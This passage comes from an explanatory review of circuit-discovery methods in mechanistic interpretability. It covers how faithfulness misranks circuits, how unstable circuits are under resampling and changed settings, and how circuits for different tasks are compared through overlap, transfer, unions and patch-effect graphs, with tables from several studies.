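Other measures of faithfulness did only slightly better overall than the KL divergence. Across the four methods, the KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs of discovered circuits, the probability difference 17.6%, and the logit difference 16.4%.

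The losses in these pairs are mostly small. The researchers tested each circuit on 100 prompts with activations from three other prompts each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Many of the misranked circuits are nearly tied, and chance differences between the validation and test prompts could reverse their order. The circuit with the better held-out behaviour also may not be closer to the real mechanism. The held-out score is measured with everything outside the circuit ablated and counts only the top answer, so a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely and still score worse because of a few prompts where the top answers are nearly tied. The large losses under zero ablation are harder to dismiss.

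Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the whole model. Ablation replaces some of those signals, which may harm one circuit's performance less than another's for reasons unrelated to how well each captures the mechanism.

To test this, they took 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a percentage point. For each pair, they made up to 50 attempts at restoring the intact model's signals on randomly chosen groups of ablated edges. In 96 pairs, at least one attempt led faithfulness to rank the better circuit higher on both the validation prompts and the new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, which typically meant the inputs to a single node. With 50 attempts per pair, some rankings might change by luck, so it would help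 to know how often the same procedure overturns a correct ranking. Still, the result shows that the choice between two circuits can depend on a few edges that the test has ablated.

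## Does the same search find the same circuit twice?

The same search often fails to find the same circuit twice. Running it on a slightly different set of prompts can return a noticeably different set of edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) explains this by treating a circuit as a statistical estimate. An edge's patch effect varies from prompt to prompt, so its importance is an average over all the prompts that could represent the task. Researchers can only estimate that average from a sample. The search then applies a cut-off to the estimates, so small errors can change which edges end up in the circuit.

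Suppose a search keeps every edge that scores at least 0.50. The scores below are invented.

| Edge | True average | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The first sample gives a circuit with edges A and B, and the second gives one with edges A, C and D. The circuits share one of four distinct edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.25, even though no estimate is off by more than 0.05.

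Méloux and colleagues measured how much real scores vary by patching every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, prompt by prompt, on IOI and greater-than. An edge's standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its average effect, and with EAP's estimates it often exceeded the average. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the error, typically to about 5% of the average effect with exact patching and 10% or more with EAP. For a score near 0.5, an error of 0.025 or 0.05 is enough to reshuffle B, C and D but not to remove A.

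### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues then tested whole circuits. They bootstrapped 100 new datasets, drawing prompts from the original with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. In separate experiments they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits, with circuit error in brackets. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

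| Task and model | Resampled | New prompts | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
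| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | – |

The table leaves out subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where every circuit was the same single edge, so the overlap was trivially 1. The paper's overall averages are 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80. The first two include that case, while the third includes no agreement circuits. Across the five combinations with all three tests, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

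Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because bootstrapping is meant to imitate drawing new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise. But the circuit error for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B also fell from 0.66 to 0.15, so the experiments may have differed in more than their prompts.

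They also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. The Llama circuits are weak evidence for this because many are tiny and inaccurate. With the default settings, the IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had seven edges and disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of only 6/8 = 0.75. The GPT-2 result for IOI is more informative. Its overlap of 0.67 is equivalent to two 20-edge circuits sharing 16 edges, and the GPT-2 circuits agreed with the model on 89% of prompts.

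### Changing the settings

Changing the method while keeping the prompts fixed can have a larger effect. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG on inputs found 20 edges. EAP found 12, nine of which were among those 20, and EAP-IG on activations found five, only one of which was. All three circuits disagreed with the model on 10% or 11% of prompts, so their behaviour gives no reason to prefer one. In Llama-3.2-1B, the size of the IOI circuit ranged from 5 to 448 edges depending on the settings.

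Méloux and colleagues also varied several choices at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and got 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and about half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits. Seven edges appeared in more than 70%. The two most common lead from MLP 10 to the logits and from MLP 9 to MLP 10, which fits the circuit found by hand. So the circuits all fall within a small part of the model and often share a few edges, but their other edges vary.

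When the researchers corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, the selected edges also changed with the noise's amplitude. Across amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2.

More prompts or better estimates might remove some of this instability. Non-identifiability is a harder problem because several circuits fit the evidence equally well even with unlimited data. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe earlier work in which Méloux and others listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions and found that a single network could have many different circuits with zero error.

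### Variants of one task

Averaging over prompts makes most sense if the model handles them all the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption with 32 variants of four tasks. Their IOI variants included sentences with three people, passive sentences, and sentences with "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. The other tasks were addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads what each box contains and has to name the object in one of them. For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

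The average overlap between variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of change. Circuits found on two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, while two random sets of the same size would overlap by 0.026. Much of the difference between variants could therefore be sampling noise.

Testing whether circuits transfer between prompt variants is more direct. Rai and colleagues ran each circuit on another variant's prompts and compared its faithfulness with that of the circuit found on those prompts. They counted a transfer as failed only if the circuit's faithfulness fell short by more than resampling the test prompts would explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

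In Qwen2.5, entity-binding circuits transferred in only one direction. On questions about the last of eight boxes, the circuit found for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.27, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found for the last box. But the last box's circuit worked well on questions about the first box. When transfer fails in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Failure in both directions is better evidence of different mechanisms. In all three models, transfer between IOI with names and IOI with letters failed in both directions.

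Edge overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit for one task would work on another. In Llama-3.1, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three overlapped by 0.36, and the two worked equally well on both kinds of sum. The IOI circuits for names and letters overlapped by 0.38, but neither worked on the other's task. These circuits are also very large, with about 50,000 edges, or 5% of Llama's roughly one million.

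### How the mix of prompts shapes the circuit

Rai and colleagues also searched for a single circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. The table shows the faithfulness of the resulting circuits in Llama-3.1, which are all the same size.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
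| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on addition and entity binding as the circuit found separately for each task. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism. The same pattern appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG, and in seven of the nine tested with EAP.

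This happens because the search averages each edge's effect over all the prompts. Suppose edge A has an effect of 10 on half the prompts and zero on the rest, while edge B has the opposite pattern. Both average 5, so a cut-off of 3 keeps both, although the model never uses them on the same prompt. If the model uses B on only a fifth of the prompts, B's average is 2 and it drops out of the circuit. The model hasn't changed, so whether B counts as part of the mechanism depends on the mix of prompts, which the person who wrote the dataset chose, perhaps without knowing it would have this effect.

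Rai and colleagues varied these proportions in GPT-2 small by mixing IOI and sequence completion prompts. With no IOI prompts in the search, the circuit's faithfulness on IOI was −0.47. Once IOI made up 40% of the prompts, the circuit did as well on IOI as one found on IOI alone.

Their remedy is to score every edge separately for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. The clustering separated different tasks perfectly in three mixed datasets. Within a task, they had to specify the number of clusters. The method separated the variants in the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, but the resulting circuits were clearly specialised in only four of them. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

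### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues the opposite, that different circuits need not mean different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the model sees five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the same five words again. It has to produce the target. The rule is the same for any words, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixture, with three separate sets of prompts for each.

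Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them, and the gap was at most 0.032 in all five models. Nearly all of the variation was therefore between individual prompt sets, regardless of band.

The circuits nevertheless did almost the same job. Each circuit kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy on another set of prompts from its own band. The researchers also added the edges found in only one band's circuit to the core of edges found in all five conditions. The resulting accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Adding the same number of random edges had little effect. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

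Their explanation is that ACDC keeps only some of the model's redundant routes, and a small difference in the prompts can change which ones it keeps. When they ranked the edges with EAP-IG, the core edges fell well inside the cut-off, while most of the edges found in only one band fell near or beyond it, like B, C and D in the invented example.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In the six models where ablation confirmed that these two rules used different components, circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

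The evidence that word frequency makes no difference is good but not complete. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words got 92% of common-word prompts right, while circuits found on common words got only 72% of rarer-word prompts right. The circuits for rarer words were somewhat larger, which may explain the gap. The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts from different frequency bands, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. But they chose the layer where this worked best, usually close to the output. By then the model may already have computed the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model computed it differently for common and rarer words.

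These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, who changed the sentence structure and the kind of names as well as individual words. Both studies rely on transfer because edge overlap doesn't show whether two circuits compute the same thing. Transfer doesn't always show this either, since a circuit that combines two mechanisms can work on both kinds of prompt.

### Stability and generalisation

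So far, instability has been a problem with the method. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats it as information about the model. If a model really has a general procedure for addition, it should use the same components for short and long numbers. Sun divides a task into subtasks, scores all the edges for each one, and defines

circuit stability = average rank correlation between the edge scores of two subtasks

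Comparing whole rankings avoids the cut-off that makes separate circuits so sensitive to small errors.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2b, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each operand. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families, including one for operands of equal length and others for a longer first or second operand. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern. It was 67% for two six-digit numbers, 22% for a six-digit and a seven-digit number, and 48% for two seven-digit numbers. Accuracy also depended on the order of the operands, even though the sum doesn't. It was 70% for a six-digit number plus a two-digit one, and 47% for a two-digit number plus a six-digit one.

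Whether a change in the circuit is a bad sign depends on the task. In logical expressions that use only "not", adding parentheses never changes the answer, but phi-1.5 had significantly different edge rankings with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. If the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should process the two forms differently. The rankings again differed, but accuracy held up much better.

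A third experiment tested two larger models on judging whether statements about sports are plausible. Asking the models to reason step by step raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability. The subtasks were random fifths of the dataset, so, as Sun acknowledges, the experiment measures the sampling variance of the edge scores rather than differences between subtasks.

The link to generalisation is a correlation in a few models and tasks. Different edges could also carry out the same procedure. Sun accepts this and argues that duplicate mechanisms are a disadvantage, because simpler models should generalise better. But Pythia-1.4b got at least 93% of copying prompts right in every frequency band, even though its circuits overlapped little. That comparison used selected edges rather than full rankings, so it doesn't refute Sun's claim, but it shows that a model can behave reliably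 even when its circuits are unstable.

### Proposed practices

Méloux and colleagues recommend running every search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting the average overlap and the variation in circuit error. They also recommend reporting how the circuit changes with the search settings and the corruption. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which none of the resampled circuits in the table above would meet. A fixed threshold is harder for small circuits to meet, and overlap counts every edge equally, so a low score can hide a stable core surrounded by interchangeable edges. The benchmark team that dropped edges with unstable signs found that bootstrapping can also improve the search.

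Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running at least three searches on separate samples and keeping the edges that most of the searches select. In their study, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. They also recommend testing circuits on each other's prompts before claiming that they represent different mechanisms. These tests should keep only the selected edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of each selected component. Doing so raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points and made an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

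Repeating a search 100 times is practical mainly with gradient methods, since ACDC would need around 1,000 GPU-hours to do it for one of the copying circuits. Where repetition is practical, Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting a distribution over possible circuits instead of a single graph. A simple version would list, for each edge, the share of bootstrap runs that selected it.

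## How are circuits for different tasks compared?

Researchers compare circuits to find out whether a model reuses the same parts for different tasks. If every task had a separate circuit, each circuit would tell us little about the model as a whole. Researchers can count the parts that two circuits share, or run one task's circuit on another task's prompts, but the two methods often give different results.

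### Counting shared parts

Researchers usually compare circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of different edges in the two combined. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 contain 150 different edges, so their overlap is 50/150 = 0.33, even though each shares half its edges with the other.

Whether 0.33 is high depends on how much two random circuits would overlap. If each circuit is a random share p of the model's edges, an edge lands in both with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p², so

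expected overlap ≈ p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

If two circuits each contain a random 5% of the edges, their expected overlap (intersection over union) is about 0.026. Search methods don't pick edges at random, and if a method tends to select edges from the same parts of the model whatever the task, its circuits will overlap far more.

Overlap is also low when circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 100 edges lies entirely inside one of 400, their overlap is only 0.25. Some researchers therefore also divide the number of shared parts by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives 1 in this case.

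### Running a circuit on another task

One can test whether the circuit for task B works on task A by running it on A's prompts, as Rai and colleagues did with variants of the same task. Only the list of edges comes from B, while the clean and corrupted values come from A. Researchers often divide the circuit's faithfulness on A by the faithfulness of A's own circuit. If B's circuit scores 0.48 on A and A's own circuit scores 0.60, B's circuit is 80% as faithful on A as A's own.

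In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) give clear examples of transfer and overlap disagreeing. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer to edit strings of symbols, then learned a mask over its individual activations for each of ten operations. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "repeat" writes it twice, and "echo" doubles the last symbol. "Reverse" reverses the order of the symbols, "swap" exchanges the first and last, and "shift" moves the first to the end.

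| Operations | Overlap | First circuit on second task | Second circuit on first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, copy | 0.27 | 90% | 0% |
| Echo, copy | 0.39 | 83% | 0% |
| Reverse, swap | 0.42 | 1% | 27% |
| Reverse, shift | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns show accuracy. Random circuits of these sizes would overlap by less than 0.1, so all four pairs share many more activations than they would by chance. But reverse and swap transfer badly even though they overlap the most, and the repeat circuit copies well despite having the lowest overlap.

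These transfer tests are stricter than the procedure above because Mondorf and colleagues replaced the ablated activations with their averages on the circuit's original task. Those averages may push the model towards that task even when the prompt requires a different one.

A transfer score can also be high because two tasks have mostly the same answer. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit's output probabilities match the model's. It scored 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping require different symbols.

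### Early evidence of reuse

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) used path patching to compare GPT-2 medium's circuits for IOI and for a task about the colours of objects. A typical prompt in the colour task mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil.

The two circuits share 25 of the 32 attention heads that appear in either, an overlap of 0.78. Both follow the outline of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but they differ in the step before the mover heads copy the answer. The colour task uses "content gatherer" heads instead of inhibition heads. These steer the mover heads towards the object in the question rather than away from a repeated name.

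GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three colours given. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. As expected from the IOI circuit, the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

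This experiment is better evidence of shared computation than the overlap, because it tests how the shared heads work together. However, the researchers had to supply the wrong colours themselves, so it shows only that the mover heads can use an inhibition signal in the colour task. The model may be unable to produce a useful signal by itself.

A model can also keep the same algorithm during training while the heads that carry it out change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) follows circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual components of the IOI circuit changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Name mover heads appeared at similar points in training across model sizes, and larger models had larger circuits.

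### The effect of granularity

High overlap between two circuits means little if every other task has much the same circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) checked for this with six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard ARC science questions. It used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters each.

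For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the nodes selected in at least half of its examples. They built circuits from attention heads and whole MLPs, and separately from individual MLP neurons, and measured two properties:

- Consistency is the average share of an example's selected nodes that belong to the task's circuit. If an example selects 24 nodes and 21 of them are in the circuit, the share is 88%.
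- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average loss from zeroing the other five tasks' circuits. If the losses are 60 and 40 percentage points, the gap is 20.

| Nodes | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
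| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs are consistent across examples of a task, but zeroing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as zeroing the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next. Replacing activations with their means instead of zeros gave similar results.

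The lack of specificity makes sense given how much the circuits overlap. In the Gemma 2 models, the circuits of heads and MLPs that EAP-IG finds for any two tasks overlap by 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic are identical.

Some of the overlap between circuits follows from the number of nodes available. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so the top 10% is about 24 nodes, and EAP-IG selects mostly MLPs. If all 24 were MLPs, any two circuits would share at least 22 of them, an overlap of at least 22/26 = 0.85. The formula for random circuits gives only 0.05, but it assumes that every node is equally likely to be selected.

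Neuron circuits overlap by at most 0.19, except for those of the two ARC tasks, which overlap by 0.35 to 0.56. These circuits contain so few of the model's neurons that even a very small overlap can exceed chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit has 851 neurons and shares an average of 25 with another task's circuit. The overlap is less than 0.01, but the number of shared neurons is about three times what chance would produce.

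Each MLP in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. If each MLP is treated as a single node, two tasks could use completely different neurons in every MLP and still have identical circuits, so overlap at this level can't show that the tasks share a computation.

Smaller units cause a different problem. Li and Subramani also built an IOI circuit from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, while zeroing each example's own top features made the correct name much less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and the features that select the name vary between examples.

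The components that all tasks share may be general-purpose. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of these heads gave 76% of its attention to the start-of-text marker. Another attended to the important tokens in several tasks, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI.

The components that remained after removing the shared ones were not generally task-specific either. Li and Subramani used a stricter version of the circuits, keeping only components selected in every example, and zeroed those that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, it reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

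Merullo and colleagues' result is less exposed to this problem, because their overlap of 0.78 counts only attention heads. They also point out that the greater-than and IOI circuits in GPT-2 small share almost no heads, so circuits for different tasks don't always have a high overlap.

The search method can affect overlap more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. In Mondorf and colleagues' model, mean-ablation and zero-ablation circuits for the same operation overlapped by only 0.19 to 0.54. Comparing tasks therefore makes sense only when all the circuits come from the same method and kind of ablation.

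### Language and arithmetic

The human brain seems to process language and arithmetic largely separately. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested whether language models do too. They used EAP-IG on ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, kept the top 2.5% of edges, and ran every circuit on every task.

The table shows the faithfulness of five of the circuits in Qwen3-8B, before the scores are divided by the score of the task's own circuit. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task the researchers ran it on. "Spelling out" means writing an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" in words. "Parsing arithmetic" means naming the operation to do first, and "parsing sentences" means finding the main word of a sentence's innermost phrase.

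| Circuit | Calculation | Spelling out | Parsing arithmetic | Parsing sentences | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parsing arithmetic | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

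The calculation and spelling-out tasks use the same expressions, but the calculation circuit was much worse at spelling them out than the spelling-out circuit. The circuits for calculating with digits and with number words were almost interchangeable. The circuits therefore seem to depend more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt.

The circuits for the two parsing tasks, one in language and one in arithmetic, each did badly on the other task, even though both tasks require the model to work out how parts of an expression group together. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits for language and arithmetic are largely separate.

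The separation is less clear in one direction. The calculation circuit is useless for subject-verb agreement, but the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on calculation. This is 40% of the calculation circuit's score and the same as the score of the circuit for parsing arithmetic. It would help to know how a random circuit of the same size scores on calculation.

Agreement circuits also did surprisingly well on parsing arithmetic, perhaps because the main test scored only the first token of the answer. For "6 + 2 * 5", the model had to prefer "2" as the start of "2 * 5". When the researchers scored the whole answer, most of the language circuits did worse.

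Fixing the circuit size can also make transfer look better. Spelling out may need fewer than 2.5% of the edges, and the extra edges could help with calculation. When Kisako and colleagues instead used the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits transferred less well.

To group the tasks, they clustered circuits with similar rows in the full ten-by-ten table, using scores relative to each task's own circuit. Language and arithmetic circuits mostly fell into different groups. The groupings were moderately similar across models, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.45 to 0.63, depending on the number of clusters. The index is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups.

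Circuits in the same cluster aren't necessarily interchangeable. The two parsing circuits sometimes fell close together even though they transferred badly to each other, presumably because circuits that fail on most of the same tasks have similar rows.

Kisako and colleagues also warn against treating low overlap as proof of independent mechanisms, since a few shared edges may account for much of the model's behavior on both tasks.

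### When one mechanism includes another

Transfer in only one direction can suggest that one mechanism includes another, as with the entity-binding circuits in Qwen2.5. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) found such a case in protein language models, which predict missing amino acids in protein sequences. Many proteins contain a segment twice, and mutations sometimes make the copies differ. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, so that the model could use the other copy to predict it.

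One study found circuits for exact repeats in random sequences, exact repeats in natural proteins, and approximate repeats in natural proteins. In the model ESM-3, the circuit for approximate repeats contained most of the components in the other two. It also performed slightly better on exact repeats than the circuits found for those tasks, with relative scores above 1. The circuits for exact repeats did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats.

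The approximate-repeat circuit has an advantage because it is larger, with about 17% of the model's components compared with 14% for the other circuit. Still, the most likely explanation is that the circuits share a mechanism and the larger one has extra parts for handling mutations. Pomerants and colleagues found neurons in the approximate-repeat circuit that respond to groups of biochemically similar amino acids, which could help the model match segments that are not identical.

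### Adding and subtracting circuits

If circuits were independent modules, combining two of them should give a model that can do both tasks. Mondorf and colleagues tried this by taking the union of two circuits, which keeps every activation in either one. The table shows accuracy for the repeat circuit, the reverse circuit and their union.

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
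| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Union | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The union of the two circuits can echo a string, which neither circuit can do alone. Echoing somewhat resembles repeating a string until the first copy ends and then taking the first step of reversing it, but the researchers did not establish that the union works this way. They suggest more generally that adding the reverse circuit moves the activations towards those of another task the model knows.

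More surprisingly, the union contains the whole reverse circuit but can hardly reverse a string. Activations outside the union keep their average values from the repeat task, and the added repeat activations may also interfere. A circuit's behaviour depends on the activations outside it, so we can't assume that a union can perform every task whose circuit it contains.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used intersections and differences instead. They studied why a language model can judge the same text differently depending on whether it must give a score from 1 to 5 or a label such as "yes" or "no". For each dataset, they found one circuit for scores and one for labels. They call the shared part the "latent evaluator" and the parts found in only one circuit "task formatters". For grammaticality judgments in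 Gemma-3-12B, they analyzed 17 attention heads, of which three were in both circuits, nine only in the score circuit and five only in the label circuit.

A component shared between tasks may be one that every task needs, so Feldhus and colleagues zeroed the latent evaluator and tested the models' general knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, but zeroing an equally large random set of components lowered it to 20%. Four of the five models passed this test on most of the knowledge questions. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the latent evaluator lowered accuracy on the clinical questions from 79% to 18%, while zeroing random components lowered it only to 56%, so its latent evaluator also matters for factual knowledge.

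The comparison uses only three random sets per model, and in Qwen2.5-14B their results on the clinical questions had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Zeroing a random set that includes one essential MLP could severely impair the model, which would make zeroing the latent evaluator look harmless by comparison.

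## How are patch effects from many prompts turned into one graph?

Comparing circuits by overlap or transfer requires a separate search for each task, and each search adds its own cut-off and instability. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, skip the search and build a graph directly from patch effects. Every graph has the same nodes, and an edge summarises how the effects of patching two nodes are related across many prompts. They call each pairing of a task with a way of corrupting its prompts a slice. Each slice gives one table of patch effects.

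### The table of patch effects

The researchers use denoising and score it by the right answer's logit. On each pair of prompts, the effect of restoring a node u is

E(u) = logit with u restored − logit in the corrupted run

Each node in the experiments is the residual stream at one layer and token position, although nodes could also include attention and MLP outputs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so prompts of 10 tokens give 120 nodes. With 100 pairs of prompts, a slice becomes a table with a row for each pair and a column for each node, and filling it takes 12,000 patched runs.

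Restoring a residual-stream node restores everything the model has computed at that position up to that layer, so a large effect doesn't identify the head or MLP responsible. The effect is also measured on a single logit rather than a logit difference, so a patch that raised every logit equally would count as an effect even though it left the model's probabilities unchanged.

The paper's node count doesn't quite match its heatmaps. A total of 120 nodes implies 10 token positions for every corruption, but the heatmaps show 11 for two of the corruptions and 10 for the third. This matters because two slices are comparable only if a given column refers to the same part of the sentence in both.

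### Three ways to corrupt an IOI prompt

The clean prompts resemble "Alice gave Bob a book. Bob thanked", which should continue with "Alice". The study corrupts them in three ways:

- "Name swap" replaces one of the names with a distractor.
- "ABBA" exchanges the two names throughout, which gives "Bob gave Alice a book. Alice thanked".
- "Second-subject swap" changes only the subject of the second sentence, which gives "Alice gave Bob a book. Alice thanked".

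The last two corruptions contain the same names equally often, and the correct completion of both is now "Bob". But ABBA leaves the repeated name in the same place in the pattern, while the second-subject swap moves it. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit carry the repeated name and its position as separate signals, so the two corruptions should affect these heads differently.

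The effects also differ in size. Averaged over eight prompts, the 99th-percentile effect across nodes was about 5.5 logits for ABBA, 3.2 for the name swap and 1.3 for the second-subject swap. The largest effects were concentrated in layers 5 to 10 in all three slices.

The second-subject swap leaves the clean and corrupted prompts identical up to the second sentence. GPT-2's heads attend only to the current and earlier positions, so all activations before the changed word are also identical, and patching them has no effect. The table's columns for these activations are therefore zero on every prompt. A correlation with a constant column is undefined, so the software has to assign it a value. Otherwise, rounding errors could produce arbitrary correlations.

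### Three kinds of edge

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri define three ways to calculate the weight of an edge from u to v.

| Edge weight | Formula | Extra cost after filling the table |
|---|---|---|
| Co-influence | correlation of E(u) and E(v) across prompts | almost none |
| Partial correlation | −Pᵤᵥ / √(Pᵤᵤ Pᵥᵥ) | one matrix inversion |
| Direct influence | average of E(u,v) − E(u) | one run for every pair of nodes on every prompt |

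P is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the patch effects, and E(u,v) is the effect of restoring both nodes in the same run. There are 7,140 pairs among 120 nodes, so measuring direct influence takes 714,000 more runs for a slice of 100 prompts. The computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of nodes, but inverting a 120-by-120 matrix is trivial for a computer.

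The researchers regard direct influence as the causal quantity they want to measure, and the two correlations as substitutes that take less compute. They built complete graphs only from the correlations.

### Common causes

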